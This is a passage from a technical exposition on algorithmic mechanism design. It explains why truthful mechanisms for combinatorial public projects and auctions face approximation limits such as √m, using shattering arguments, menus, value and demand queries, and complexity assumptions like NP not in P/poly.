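Very little welfare depends on solving the NP-hard part. With 10,000 resources and k = 100, a ratio of 5 guarantees a shattered set E of six resources. If the graph on E consists of two separate triangles, the best welfare is 100 + 6 − 4 = 102. A planner who could rely on honest reports might ignore E, choose any 100 resources outside it and get 100. If E has at most m^α resources for some α below ¼, the fraction of the best welfare this shortcut achieves approaches 1 as m grows, because the graph has fewer than m^(2α) edges, a vanishing fraction of k = √m. As in the communication proof, a truthful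 mechanism has to solve the hard problem to gain the last small part of the welfare.

### From a good guarantee to an algorithm

Suppose that a deterministic truthful mechanism runs in polynomial time and guarantees a ratio of m^(1/2−ε). For now, we also assume that it is maximal-in-range. Then the following procedure finds the size of the smallest vertex cover in a graph with d vertices, if d is large. We ignore rounding.

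1. Choose a positive constant α below both ε and ¼, and set m = d^(1/α) and k = √m.
2. By the counting lemma and the Sauer-Shelah lemma, the mechanism's range shatters a set E of m^α = d resources. Match the vertices to these resources.
3. Write down the coverage valuation based on the graph. It has fewer than d² + m elements, so its description has polynomial length.
4. Run the mechanism, calculate the welfare of the set it chooses, and subtract this from k + q.

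The running time is polynomial in m, and therefore also in d, because m is a fixed power of d. The exponent can be large. For example, if the mechanism takes m² steps and α is 0.1, the procedure takes d^20 steps. This would be useless in practice, but it would still solve an NP-hard problem in polynomial time, setting aside the question of how to find E.

### Why prices do not help

A truthful mechanism can attach prices to outcomes, so it need not be maximal-in-range. We can handle these prices without characterising all truthful mechanisms by supposing that every agent except agent 1 has zero value for every set. Social welfare is then agent 1's value, and the approximation guarantee still applies. Dughmi and Vondrák point out that every mechanism for n agents therefore contains a mechanism for one agent. Agent 1 faces a fixed menu of sets, each with its own price, and the mechanism must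 choose the set that maximises agent 1's value minus the price.

The prices could lead the planner to the wrong answer. In the triangle example, suppose that any set containing a resource from E costs 5 and all other sets are free. The agent then prefers ten outside resources, worth 10, to a set worth 11 that costs 5. The planner would calculate 10 + 3 − 10 = 3 and wrongly conclude that the smallest cover has three vertices. Multiplying all the agent's values by 11 prevents this error, because the two sets are then worth 110 and 121, and the difference of 11 exceeds the price of 5.

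Multiplying by k + 1 is always enough. As in the communication proof, we can consider only the sets that the mechanism chooses for agents with a target set, because there are enough of these sets to shatter E. An agent with a target set values every set between 0 and k, so no set on the menu can be more than k cheaper than the one the agent gets.

Suppose the agent's valuation is k + 1 times the valuation based on the graph. One of the sets that shatter E has the highest welfare. By moving from this set to one with lower welfare, the agent would lose at least k + 1 in value and save at most k in price. The mechanism must therefore choose a set with the highest welfare, and the planner can divide that welfare by k + 1 to find τ.

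Buchfuhrer uses a larger factor, more than 2m times the largest price, and states his theorem for scaled coverage valuations. With a factor of only k + 1, we can avoid scaling by replacing each element with k + 1 copies, which gives an ordinary coverage valuation whose description still has polynomial length. Dughmi credits the √m barrier for these valuations to Buchfuhrer, Schapira and Singer.

The same method removes the weights and bonuses of an affine maximiser. If only agent 1 values anything, the mechanism maximises c(S) + w₁v₁(S), so −c(S)/w₁ acts as the price of S.

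Papadimitriou and colleagues used a less direct argument, based on their characterisation of truthful mechanisms. Buchfuhrer credits them with introducing the VC dimension into such proofs, and his proofs follow the same general structure. For one agent, his embedding uses set cover, the problem of covering all elements with as few sets as possible, and again counts each element twice. Vertex cover is the special case in which every element belongs to exactly two sets.

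If a planner lets a lone agent choose the set, the agent has to solve the NP-hard problem instead. An approximation algorithm such as greedy isn't truthful, even if an agent would take too long to find a lie that benefits it.

### The shattered set as advice

The procedure requires a list of the resources in E, which the Sauer-Shelah lemma doesn't provide. But E depends only on the mechanism, m, and k, not on the graph, so the same E works for every graph with d vertices.

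Listing the resources in E takes about d log₂ m bits, which is short enough to serve as P/poly advice. For each d, we can build this list into a circuit that takes a graph as input, constructs the coverage valuation and simulates the mechanism. Vertex cover then has polynomial-size circuits, and so do all other problems in NP, because they reduce to vertex cover in polynomial time.

The argument shows that NP would lie inside P/poly. This is weaker than P = NP, because the circuits might exist even if no fast algorithm can construct them. The theorem therefore has to assume slightly more than P ≠ NP.

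*The Computational Complexity of Truthfulness in Combinatorial Auctions* uses a different form of advice, without shattered sets, to prove a related limit for public projects with one coverage agent. The advice is a single number, the average price the mechanism charges over all target sets of size k. This number is short enough to serve as advice because a polynomial-time mechanism can only output prices of polynomial length.

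Coin tosses can replace the advice when Ajtai's random version of the lemma applies. The algorithm draws disjoint blocks of resources at random and matches each vertex to a block. Every resource in a block covers the edges at the block's vertex, and each resource outside the blocks covers a private element. A second resource from the same block covers no new edges and displaces an outside resource, so the maximum welfare is still k + q − τ. With high probability, some set in the range has exactly one resource from each block in a smallest cover and none from the other blocks, and this set achieves the maximum.

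An unlucky draw can only make the algorithm miss a small cover. Whatever set S the mechanism chooses, the algorithm can add one end of each uncovered edge to get a vertex cover with at most k + q − W(S) vertices, so it never reports a smaller cover than the graph has. Repeating the draw makes a miss increasingly unlikely. Problems with fast randomised algorithms that can err only by missing a "yes" form the class RP, which lies inside BPP. The conclusion would be NP = RP, which is less plausible than NP inside P/poly. This version of the lemma does not work for ratios as weak as m^(1/2−ε) with ε below ½, because the guaranteed range is too small.

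### How far the limit reaches

The argument from one agent's menu works only if that agent's best set is NP-hard to find. It applies to every class of valuations that includes the coverage valuations, because a mechanism for the larger class must also be truthful and achieve its guarantee for coverage valuations. It does not apply to many simpler classes. For an agent with capped values, the k most valuable resources are always a best choice. Finding a best choice is even easier for an agent who wants one of two resources.

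In these classes, the problem is hard only because several agents want different things, and a price list for one agent doesn't represent their conflict. *Computation and incentives in combinatorial public projects* and Buchfuhrer's thesis place an NP-hard problem on the shattered set for several such classes. The table shows which mechanisms the resulting √m limits apply to. It omits factors of m^ε and assumes that NP is not contained in P/poly.

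| Agents | Problem placed on E | One agent's best set | Deterministic mechanisms that the √m limit covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One or more with coverage valuations | Set cover | NP-hard to find | All truthful ones |
| Two with capped values | Subset sum | Easy to find | Maximal-in-range ones |
| Three with several needs | Three-dimensional matching | Easy to find | Maximal-in-range ones |
| Many who each want one of two resources | Vertex cover | Easy to find | Maximal-in-range ones |

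The last row uses the same graph as before but divides the welfare among many agents. Each edge becomes an agent who wants either of two resources, and each private element becomes an agent who wants one. Social welfare doesn't change, so a maximal-in-range mechanism still has to solve vertex cover. Buchfuhrer again uses two agents for each edge to avoid ties.

Other truthful mechanisms can avoid the problem. In the vote described earlier, the planner chooses the k resources named by the most agents. In the triangle example, each vertex gets two votes and each outside resource gets one, so with k = 10 the vote selects all three vertices and seven outside resources. The welfare is 10, while the maximum is 11. The vote does not reveal the smallest cover, but it is truthful and always achieves at least half of the maximum welfare.

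Buchfuhrer proves more generally that if each agent may name up to ℓ resources and is satisfied by any one of them, the vote is truthful and has a ratio of ℓ. This ratio is exact. Suppose there are ℓ agents and k = ℓ. The first agent names ℓ resources, and each of the others names one resource that no one else names, so every named resource gets one vote. If the tie-break selects the first agent's ℓ resources, only that agent is satisfied, although the planner could have satisfied all ℓ agents. Once ℓ reaches √m, the vote's guarantee is no better than that of the block mechanism.

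For two agents with capped values, the hard problem is subset sum: given some positive whole numbers, decide whether any of them add up to a target t. Each resource j in E represents a number wⱼ, and M is the largest of these numbers. Agent 1 values j at 2wⱼ, up to a cap of 2t, and places no value on outside resources. Agent 2 values j at M − wⱼ and every outside resource at M, with a cap too high to matter. If the chosen numbers add up to s, the welfare is

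min(2s, 2t) + kM − s = kM + t − |t − s|.

The maximum welfare is kM + t if some of the numbers add up to the target t, and less otherwise. For example, suppose the numbers are 3, 5 and 8, the target is 11, and k = 10. Choosing 3 and 8 gives a welfare of 91, while choosing 5 and 8 gives 89.

Buchfuhrer's algorithm for honest agents relies on rounding. To come within 1% of the best welfare with 100 resources, it divides each agent's scale of values into 20,000 steps. For each of the 400 million pairs of steps, it keeps the smallest set it finds that gives the two agents values in those steps. But a maximal-in-range mechanism has to distinguish hitting the target from missing it by 1, and rounding can erase that difference.

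When agents have several needs, adding a third agent can make an easy problem hard. Suppose each resource in E is a possible assignment of a worker to a machine for a particular shift. Agent 1 values a set of assignments by the number of different workers in it, agent 2 by the number of different machines, and agent 3 by the number of different shifts. If there are r of each, then r assignments have a total value of 3r only if no two of them share a worker, a machine or a shift. Deciding whether such assignments exist is the three-dimensional matching problem, which is NP-hard. With only the first two agents, the planner only has to match workers to machines, which is easy.

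To place this problem on E, Buchfuhrer makes each outside resource worth 1/(k + 1) to agent 1. The outside resources in a set are then together worth less than one additional worker, machine or shift, but they still make it best to use as few assignments as possible.

Truthful mechanisms outside the VCG family may still do much better than √m in the second and third rows of the table, as the vote does in the fourth. For some simple classes, a planner can also find the best set in polynomial time. This is true when the number of agents is fixed and each agent values a set at the value of its best single resource. If there are at most k agents, the planner includes each agent's favourite resource. If there are more, k is smaller than the fixed number of agents, so there are only polynomially many sets to check.

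When valuations are not submodular, a constant ratio can be hard to achieve even with honest agents. Suppose each agent has several lists of prices for the resources and values a set at the highest total that any list gives. If the number of agents is fixed, the planner can try every combination of one list per agent and choose the best k resources for each combination. With many agents, Buchfuhrer shows that no polynomial-time algorithm achieves a constant ratio even if everyone is honest, unless all problems in NP have algorithms that take only slightly longer than polynomial time. Schapira and Singer likewise found that small departures from submodularity rule out constant ratios. The √m limit for maximal-in-range mechanisms still holds for these agents, but truthfulness no longer accounts for all of the loss.

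### What the theorem assumes about computation

If P = NP, the gap disappears for succinct valuations whose values are easy to calculate. For these valuations, deciding whether some set of k resources has a total welfare of at least w is in NP, because the set itself is a short proof that the answer is yes. A polynomial-time algorithm for this problem could find the highest such w by binary search, and a similar algorithm could then find a best set by deciding on one resource at a time. Running this procedure once with all agents and once without each agent would give the VCG outcome and payments in polynomial time, so the mechanism would be truthful and lose no welfare.

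Anyone who proved the computational theorem without an assumption would therefore also prove P ≠ NP.

It is also possible that P ≠ NP but NP lies inside P/poly. VCG would then have polynomial-size circuits for each number of resources and agents and each length of valuation, but planners might be unable to construct them efficiently. The theorem doesn't settle whether an ordinary polynomial-time mechanism could beat √m in that case. If polynomial-time mechanisms can also use advice, the best ratio of a deterministic truthful mechanism for coverage valuations would be 1 if NP lies inside P/poly and √m, up to factors of m^ε, if it doesn't.

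Lance Fortnow (2026), in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, discusses the October 2026 refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the logic problem 3-SAT requires exponential time. The theorem does not rely on this hypothesis, and an algorithm that takes less than exponential time can still be slower than any polynomial-time algorithm.

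## Auctions: hardness under limited computation and value queries

In a combinatorial auction with m items and n bidders, an allocation gives each bidder i a bundle Sᵢ. No two bundles overlap, and some items may stay unsold. Social welfare is the sum of the values vᵢ(Sᵢ).

If submodular bidders are honest, a fast algorithm achieves a ratio of e/(e−1), or about 1.58, as in public projects. But the impossibility proof for public projects does not apply to auctions, because truthful auctions need not be affine maximisers and a large range need not shatter a large set.

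The baseline is a simple truthful mechanism that considers only allocations giving everything to one bidder or at most one item to each bidder, picks the best of them and charges VCG payments. The best allocation of single items can be found in polynomial time by solving a matching problem. *Limits on the Social Welfare of Maximal-In-Range Auction Mechanisms* (Buchfuhrer and Umans, 2009) proves that, with n bidders and m items, the mechanism's approximation ratio is at most min(n, 2√m) whenever no bundle is worth more than the sum of its parts.

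In the best allocation, at most √m bidders receive √m items or more. If these bidders have at least half of the welfare, one of them has at least 1/(2√m) of the total, and giving that bidder every item preserves at least that share. Otherwise, bidders with fewer than √m items have at least half of the welfare, and they retain at least 1/√m of that half if each keeps only their most valuable item. The bound of n holds because some bidder has at least 1/n of the best welfare.

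With 10,000 items and many bidders, this guarantees only 1/200 of the best welfare, compared with 63% when bidders are honest.

### Why a large range may shatter nothing

Mossel and colleagues adapted shattering to auctions with two bidders. A range shatters a set E of items if every way of dividing all of E between the bidders occurs in some allocation in the range. If the bidders value only the items in E, a maximal-in-range mechanism whose range shatters E must find the best division of E exactly.

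The Sauer-Shelah lemma does not guarantee such a set. *Amplified Hardness of Approximation for VCG-Based Mechanisms* (Dughmi, Fu and Kleinberg, 2009) gives the range of all allocations in which bidder 1 receives some of the items and the rest stay unsold as a counterexample. This range has 2^m members but shatters nothing, because bidder 2 never receives an item. Optimising over it is also trivial, since giving bidder 1 everything is always best.

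The difficulty disappears if there are two bidders and the auctioneer must sell every item. Bidder 1's bundle then determines bidder 2's, so the range is a family of sets and the ordinary lemma applies. The range must also be large. Suppose a coin toss decides which bidder wants each item. A fixed allocation gives about half of the items to the bidder who wants them, and is exponentially unlikely to do noticeably better. Any ratio below 2 by a constant therefore requires exponentially many allocations in the range.

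Mossel and colleagues conclude that no polynomial-time maximal-in-range mechanism achieves a ratio of 2 − ε here, even for capped values, unless NP is contained in P/poly. Giving all the items to the bidder who values them more achieves 2. If the bidders can have any valuations in which a bundle is never worth more than its parts combined, the limit applies to all truthful mechanisms that must sell every item, because an earlier theorem shows that they are all maximal-in-range.

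### Two bidders and unsold items

If items may stay unsold, the number of allocations matters less than how many items they conflict on. Two allocations conflict on an item if one gives it to bidder 1 and the other gives it to bidder 2. Mossel and colleagues prove that if a range has N allocations and every two of them conflict on at least δm items, the range shatters at least N^α sets, where α > 0 depends only on δ.

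The induction resembles the proof of Pajor's lemma. We divide the allocations into N/2 pairs. The two allocations in each pair give at least δm of the m items to different bidders, so some item e goes to different bidders in at least δN/2 pairs. At least δN/2 allocations therefore give e to bidder 1, and at least δN/2 give it to bidder 2. The allocations within each group agree on e, so any two of them still give at least δm of the other items to different bidders.

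By Pajor's argument, the range shatters at least as many sets as the two groups do in total, and so at least twice as many as the bound guarantees for δN/2 allocations. Each round doubles the guaranteed number of shattered sets and divides the number of allocations by 2/δ. For δ = ½, this divisor is 4, so the range shatters roughly √N sets. When N is exponential in a power of m, this exceeds the number of sets with fewer than m^β items, for some constant β > 0, so some shattered set has at least m^β items.

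A mechanism that guarantees more than ¾ of the best welfare must have a range of this kind. Take exponentially many target allocations of the m items, any two of which agree on about half of the items, and suppose each bidder wants exactly the items that the target gives them. For any two targets T and T′, the range must contain allocations R and R′ that match them on more than ¾ of the items. An item on which the targets agree can count towards both matches, but one on which they disagree can count towards both only if R and R′ give it to different bidders. If there were no such items, the two matches would total at most m + m/2 items, an average of ¾m each.

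For two bidders with capped values, polynomial-time maximal-in-range mechanisms cannot achieve a ratio of 4/3 − ε for any constant ε > 0 unless NP is contained in P/poly. If the bidders report their values honestly, a polynomial-time algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the optimum. Mossel and colleagues conjectured that the true limit for these mechanisms was 2, as it is when every item must be sold.

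### One bidder against the rest

Buchfuhrer and Umans proved the conjecture and extended it to many bidders. Unless NP is contained in P/poly, no polynomial-time maximal-in-range mechanism improves on min(n, m^(1/2−ε)) by a constant factor, even for capped values. Dughmi and colleagues independently proved the limit of n for any constant number of bidders. The two groups coauthored *Inapproximability for VCG-based combinatorial auctions* (Buchfuhrer, Dughmi and colleagues, 2010) with Mossel and colleagues.

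To deal with unsold items, Buchfuhrer and Umans look for a small group G of items such that the range contains many different ways to sell all of G. Suppose a mechanism guarantees a ratio of n/(1 + 2ε), each item is assigned to a random bidder, and each bidder values their assigned items at 1 and the others at 0. Then some allocation in the range must match this assignment on at least (1 + 2ε)m/n items. If G is also chosen at random, with s = εm/n items, some allocation in the range matches the assignment on all of G with probability more than ((1 + ε)/n)^s.

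G has n^s equally likely assignments. If the allocations in the range sell all of G in only N ways, the chance of a match is N/n^s. Therefore, at least one group G must have N ≥ (1 + ε)^s.

The ordinary Sauer-Shelah lemma applies once we write each way of selling G as a set of item-bidder pairs, such as "item 3 to bidder 2". There are s · n = εm possible pairs. If n is below √m by a factor of at least a fixed power of m, the lemma gives a shattered set of about √m pairs. Some bidder appears in at least 1/n of these pairs. This bidder can receive any combination of the items in those pairs, and the other bidders get the rest, because all of G is sold in every allocation in the range.

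The mechanism may have little control over how the other bidders divide their share, so the proof gives them identical valuations. It then encodes subset sum, much as in the public project with two capped agents. The special bidder values the item representing the number wⱼ at 2wⱼ, with total value capped at twice the target. Every other bidder values that item at wⱼ, with a cap too high to matter. Welfare is again highest when the special bidder's numbers add up to the target, so a maximal-in-range mechanism must find such numbers if they exist.

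The limit assumes that the number of bidders, n, is at most polynomial in the number of items, m. With far more bidders, the problem can become easy, because the running time is allowed to grow with n as well as m. For example, ten items can be split into groups in 115,975 ways. If there are at least that many bidders, the auctioneer can try every split and match its groups to bidders in time polynomial in n.

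### Dividing items among many bidders

Some hard problems require more than dividing items between one bidder and the rest. For example, finding the best allocation for single-minded bidders is easy when the number of bidders is constant. To embed the general problem, the range must include every possible division of many items among many bidders.

*Inapproximability of Truthful Mechanisms via Generalizations of the VC Dimension* (Daniely, Schapira and Shahaf, 2014) proves a lemma for this purpose. A range k-shatters a set of items if each item has a list of k possible recipients, where "unsold" counts as a recipient, and the range contains every combination of choices from these lists. For example, the range of all allocations in which only bidder 1 receives items 2-shatters all m items, but every item's list is "bidder 1 or unsold", which is useless for embedding a hard problem.

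Let r be the number of possible recipients of each item, and d the size of the largest set that the range k-shatters. The range then has at most

Σᵢ₌₀ᵈ C(m, i) · (k − 1)^(m−i) · C(r, k)^i

members. For k = r = 2, this is the Sauer-Shelah lemma. The powers of k − 1 are necessary because a range that gives each item only k − 1 possible recipients can have (k − 1)^m members without k-shattering anything.

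The proof applies the lemma to single-minded bidders by dividing the items at random into m^(1−3ε/4) bundles of equal size and having each bidder want one of them. A mechanism with an approximation ratio of m^(1−ε) must satisfy at least k = m^(ε/4) bidders, so some fixed group of k bidders all get their bundles with probability at least m^(−k). The range must then contain far more ways to divide some set of items among these k bidders than would be possible if each item could go to only k − 1 of them. By the lemma, there is therefore a set of m^(3ε/4) items, up to logarithmic factors, that the range can divide among the k bidders in every possible way.

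A maximal-in-range mechanism with such a range solves set packing, so no polynomial-time one achieves an approximation ratio of m^(1−ε) unless NP is contained in P/poly. The greedy auction that ranks single-minded bids by vᵢ/√|Sᵢ| is truthful, runs in polynomial time and achieves a ratio of √m, so the poor ratio comes from the restriction to maximal-in-range mechanisms, not from truthfulness.

Daniely and colleagues also found a limit to shattering arguments. For each item, they divide the bidders at random into 100 equal teams, numbered from 1 to 100. The range consists of all allocations that, for some number i, give no item to a bidder in that item's team i. Each bidder is assumed to have several price lists and to value a bundle at its highest total on any list. If we pick i at random and remove from the best allocation every item that goes to its team i, we lose 1% of the welfare on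 average, so the range always contains an allocation with at least 99% of the best welfare.

But if a group of bidders has a member in every team for each of 100 items, the range cannot give the first item to its team 1, the second to its team 2, and so on. With suitable teams, the range therefore shatters no combination in which the number of bidders and the number of items each exceed a multiple of log m and log n. For these bidders, even an almost perfect guarantee does not imply the kind of shattering that set packing needs.

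### A large menu for one bidder

Except for the limit on auctions that must sell everything, these limits leave open whether other truthful mechanisms do better. Dobzinski's *An Impossibility Result for Truthful Combinatorial Auctions with Submodular Valuations* settled this for auctioneers who use value queries. Its "direct hardness" method relies only on the fact that a truthful mechanism gives each bidder a favourite bundle from their menu.

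The proof begins with bidders whose valuations are random. Each of the n bidders wants each of the m items independently with probability 1/n, and values a bundle at 1 for each item in it that they want plus 1/m³ for each item in it that they don't. The probability that at least one bidder wants a given item is above 1 − 1/e, so the best welfare is very likely to be about 63% of m or more.

Bidder i's menu depends only on the other bidders' reports, so we can fix the menu before drawing the items that bidder i wants. A bundle S on the menu contains |S|/n wanted items on average. By a standard estimate for independent events, the chance that it contains more than 2|S|/n + 2m/n² of them is below e^(−m/n²). If every menu had far fewer than e^(m/n²) bundles, then probably no bundle on any menu would exceed this bound. The n bidders' bundles together contain at most m items, so summing the bound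 over all bidders would give a welfare of at most about 4m/n. The ratio would then be at least 0.63n/4, which is worse than n/10.

A truthful mechanism that guarantees n/10 must therefore sometimes offer one bidder a menu of roughly e^(m/n²) bundles. When n = m^(1/2−ε), the menu size is roughly e^(m^(2ε)), which is exponential in a power of m.

Even among exponentially many bundles, the favourite might be easy to find from the prices. Dobzinski therefore groups the bundles by size and price, dividing the price range from 0 to m into steps of 1/m⁵. There are only polynomially many combinations of size and price step, so at least one still contains exponentially many bundles. These bundles all have the same size k, and their prices differ by at most 1/m⁵.

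If a bidder could receive a bundle, every larger bundle on the menu that contains it costs at least 1/m³ more. The random bidders are given a value of 1/m³ for even unwanted items to ensure this gap. If the gap were smaller, a bidder would have chosen the larger bundle and could not have received the smaller one.

### Hiding the favourite bundle

Suppose this bidder now has a new submodular valuation that singles out one bundle S* in the group. A set of fewer than k items is worth t per item, where t is extremely large. The bundle S* is worth kt, and so is any larger set that contains a bundle from the group. Each other bundle in the group is worth kt − 1/m⁴. Every remaining set of k or more items is worth less than kt − m.

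The table compares S* with the alternatives on the menu.

| Alternative to S* | Value lost by switching | Price saved by switching |
|---|---|---|
| Another bundle in the group | 1/m⁴ | at most 1/m⁵ |
| A larger bundle that contains one from the group | none | none; it costs at least 1/m³ − 1/m⁵ more |
| Any other bundle | more than m | at most m |

S* is the bidder's only favourite, so a truthful mechanism must allocate it. But each value query about another bundle in the group rules out only that bundle, so in the worst case the mechanism must query all but one of the bundles in the group.

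By Dobzinski's theorem, every deterministic truthful mechanism that guarantees a ratio of m^(1/2−ε) for submodular bidders makes exponentially many value queries. With a million items and 50 bidders, such a mechanism needs more than 10^120 queries to guarantee a ratio of 5. If the bidders are honest, a greedy algorithm that gives each item in turn to the bidder whose value rises most achieves a ratio of 2 with 50 million queries. The proof method behind Dobzinski's theorem also gives the √m barrier for public projects under the flexible rule, and it applies to some randomised mechanisms.

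### Valuations that contain the mechanism

In *The Computational Complexity of Truthfulness in Combinatorial Auctions*, Dobzinski and Vondrák constructed succinctly described submodular valuations for which the limit in the value-query theorem still holds. The auctioneer receives a complete description of every valuation but may still be unable to find a bidder's favourite bundle quickly. The limit therefore does not merely reflect how little an auctioneer can learn by asking about one bundle at a time.

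The valuation in Dobzinski's construction refers to a group of bundles that depends on the mechanism and is exponentially large, so it can't be written down directly. Dobzinski and Vondrák therefore put a circuit that simulates the mechanism into the bidder's valuation. To test whether S belongs to the group with price p, the circuit runs the mechanism on a report that values each item in S at 2p and all others at 0. If S belongs to the group, the mechanism must allocate S, and the circuit can read off its price. The circuit then reruns the mechanism once for each item outside S, raising that item's value to 1/m³, to check that no larger bundle is too cheap. These simulated reports are simple sums of item values, so the definition isn't circular.

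The description must also identify the favourite bundle without making it easy to find. The construction starts from a logical formula with ℓ variables and draws a random set of items for each variable. A bundle makes the variable true if it contains an odd number of items from that set. Every bundle thus corresponds to a truth assignment. A bundle in the group gets the small bonus of 1/m⁴ if its assignment satisfies the formula.

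If the formula has a satisfying assignment and the group has more than 2^(2ℓ) bundles, at least one bundle corresponds to that assignment with probability at least 1 − 2^(−ℓ). A truthful mechanism must then allocate a bundle with the bonus, from which anyone can read off a satisfying assignment. Finding a satisfying assignment is NP-hard in general.

The reduction draws the other bidders' valuations at random, tries every combination of k and p, and repeats the process if it fails. Its only possible error is failing to find a satisfying assignment that exists. A polynomial-time deterministic truthful mechanism with a ratio of m^(1/2−ε) for these valuations would therefore imply NP = RP. The proof uses neither advice nor the Sauer-Shelah lemma.

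Dobzinski and Vondrák also proved a weaker limit for mechanisms in which bidding honestly maximises a bidder's utility only in expectation over the mechanism's coin tosses. For some constant γ > 0 and every fixed number of bidders n, no such polynomial-time mechanism achieves a ratio of n^γ for certain succinct submodular valuations, unless NP is contained in P/poly. This proof needs the advice that P/poly allows because it relies on parameters that exist but no known algorithm finds quickly.

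### Combining menus with shattering

The ordinary Sauer-Shelah lemma applies to a menu because a menu is a family of sets, even in an auction where items may stay unsold. Daniely and colleagues used this to prove a larger gap for bidders whose valuations need not be submodular. In their setting, each bidder has some set of m^ε items that accounts for almost all of the value of any bundle.

If these bidders are honest, the auctioneer can repeatedly pick the bidder who values the remaining items most and give that bidder the m^ε items they care about. This achieves an approximation ratio of 2m^ε using only value queries. But a truthful mechanism with a ratio of m^(1−ε) must sometimes offer one bidder a large group of bundles at nearly equal prices. These bundles shatter a set of items, on which Daniely and colleagues encode the vertex cover problem.

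The table shows the resulting ratios for deterministic polynomial-time mechanisms, assuming NP is not contained in P/poly. It leaves out factors of m^ε except in the last row.

| Bidders | Honesty assumed | Maximal-in-range | Truthful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capped values | constant | √m | open in 2014; √m is achievable |
| Submodular valuations that contain circuits | 1.58 | √m | √m |
| Single-minded | √m | m | √m |
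| Value concentrated on m^ε items | 2m^ε | m^(1−ε) | m^(1−ε) |

The limits for all truthful mechanisms in the second and last rows rely on valuations that describe the mechanism. They do not establish the same limits for simpler valuations, such as capped values, because a bidder's description cannot contain a circuit.

### What a demand query would reveal

In Dobzinski's construction, a single demand query reveals the hidden bundle S*. Suppose the auctioneer asks the bidder what they would buy if every item cost 1. Larger bundles cost more than S* and are worth no more, other bundles of size k are worth less, and smaller bundles save at most k but are worth at least t less. The bidder therefore answers S*.

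For the succinct valuations of Dobzinski and Vondrák, identifying a bidder's favourite bundle requires finding a satisfying assignment, so demand queries are NP-hard even for a bidder who knows the whole valuation. Their theorem thus requires the mechanism to give bidders their favourite bundles when the bidders may have no practical way to identify them. Dobzinski and Vondrák left open whether a similar limit holds when bidders can answer demand queries efficiently.

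Buchfuhrer considers this asymmetry between players and mechanism a weakness of the standard model. In his alternative, the mechanism can use some of the players' computing abilities. VCG-based mechanisms then achieve provably better ratios for some problems, but for others he proves limits as strong as those in the standard model.

With demand queries, a randomised truthful auction for submodular bidders achieves a ratio of order log m · log log m, far better than √m. In 2010, Dobzinski asked whether a deterministic truthful auction could achieve m^(1/2−ε) with polynomially many demand queries. In 2014, Daniely and colleagues still listed no gap, for submodular valuations with demand queries, between truthful mechanisms and those that assume honest bidders.

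## Auctions: what is known when only communication is limited

Dobzinski's limit on value queries does not carry over to the communication model, where the auctioneer may ask any question that has a short answer. To prove that truthfulness makes good allocations harder to find in this model, one must show that no truthful auction with limited communication finds them, but that some protocol with limited communication does when bidders are assumed to answer honestly.

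*Separating the Communication Complexity of Truthful and Non-Truthful Combinatorial Auctions* (Assadi, Khandeparkar and colleagues, 2020) points out that the computational limits do not help prove a gap here either. Those limits rely on demand queries being too slow, while bidders in the communication model can compute without a time limit. Before 2020, nobody had proved a gap of any size in this model between truthful auctions in general and algorithms for honest bidders.

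### The best deterministic auctions

The results concern five classes of valuations, each contained in the next:

- Gross substitutes: if the prices of some items rise, the bidder still wants the items in their favourite bundle whose prices have not changed.
- Submodular: returns diminish as a bundle grows.
- XOS: the bidder has several price lists and values a bundle at its highest total on any list.
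- Subadditive: a bundle is never worth more than the sum of its parts.
- General: the value never falls when items are added.

The coverage valuation in the transmitter example is submodular but violates the gross-substitutes condition. At prices of 2 for a, 1 for b and 2 for c, agent 1 buys {b, c}. If the price of b rises to 4, agent 1 buys only a, dropping c although its price has not changed.

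The table gives the best known ratios with polynomial communication, ignoring constant factors in the entries that grow with m.

| Valuations | Honesty assumed | Deterministic and truthful |
|---|---|---|
| General | √m | m/log m |
| Subadditive | 2 | √(m/log m) |
| XOS | 1.58 | √(m/log m) |
| Submodular | just under 1.58 | √(m/log m) |
| Gross substitutes | 1 | 1 |

When bidders have gross substitutes valuations, they can find the best allocation with polynomial communication, so they can use VCG. The other approximation ratios for truthful auctions come from the maximal-in-range auctions in *Settling the Communication Complexity of VCG-based Mechanisms for all Approximation Guarantees*, by Qiu and Weinberg.

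Qiu and Weinberg's auction for general valuations builds on an older one that divides the items into k chunks of equal size, with k proportional to log m, and lets each bidder receive any combination of chunks. There are only 2^k combinations, so bidders can report a value for each. But if two bidders each want a different item from the same chunk, the older auction can satisfy only one of them. The new auction therefore uses many random partitions into chunks. A random partition puts k given items into k different chunks with probability of roughly e^(−k) or more, so polynomially many partitions are enough to separate every group of k items at least once.

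A ratio of 4m/k follows from two cases. Suppose at least half of the best welfare goes to bidders who receive more than k/2 items each. There are at most 2m/k such bidders, so one of them has at least k/(4m) of the best welfare, and the auction can give that bidder everything. Otherwise, we rank the bidders who receive at most k/2 items each by value per item and accept them in order until they hold at least k/2 items in total or none are left. The accepted bidders hold at most k items and have at least k/(4m) of the best welfare. Some partition separates these items, so the auction can give every accepted bidder all the items they had in the best allocation.

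For subadditive bidders, who include XOS and submodular bidders, the auction first divides the items into √(m/k) buckets, again in many different ways. Each bidder receives either everything or a combination of chunks from one bucket.

Qiu and Weinberg also proved that maximal-in-range auctions with polynomial communication can improve on the ratios m/log m for general valuations and √m/log m for submodular ones by at most a constant factor. If the auctioneer may use only value queries, m/log m and √(m/log m) are the best ratios any deterministic truthful auction can achieve. For polynomial running time, they derived equally sharp limits from a randomised form of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. That hypothesis was refuted in October 2026, so these limits are no longer supported, but the older limits of m^(1−ε) and m^(1/2−ε) do not depend on it.

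### Counting the menus

Proving a limit on all truthful auctions requires a property that they share even when they are not maximal-in-range. Dobzinski (2016), in *Computational Efficiency Requires Simple Taxation*, found one in the bidders' menus, which depend only on the other bidders' valuations. An auction's taxation complexity is the base-2 logarithm of the number of menus that a bidder might face. This is the number of bits needed to pick out one menu from a list of them all, however complicated each menu is.

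For example, suppose Bob's price for a painting is Alice's value for it, rounded to a whole number from 1 to 2^c. Bob has 2^c possible menus, one for each price, so the taxation complexity is c. Alice sends the price in c bits and Bob accepts or refuses with one more, so the auction uses c + 1 bits.

Dobzinski proved that if an auction is truthful for general valuations, its taxation complexity is at most the number of bits it communicates. A truthful auction with little communication therefore has relatively few menus, so a short index can identify which one applies.

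A slightly weaker version, for auctions in which every bundle has a finite price, has a short proof. It mixes cases with identical transcripts, as in the lower bound for set disjointness. In each case, the bidder faces one of the possible menus and values every bundle at exactly its price, so no purchase yields a profit. At the end of the auction, the bidder sends one extra bit, which is 1 if they made a profit and 0 otherwise, so it is 0 in all these cases.

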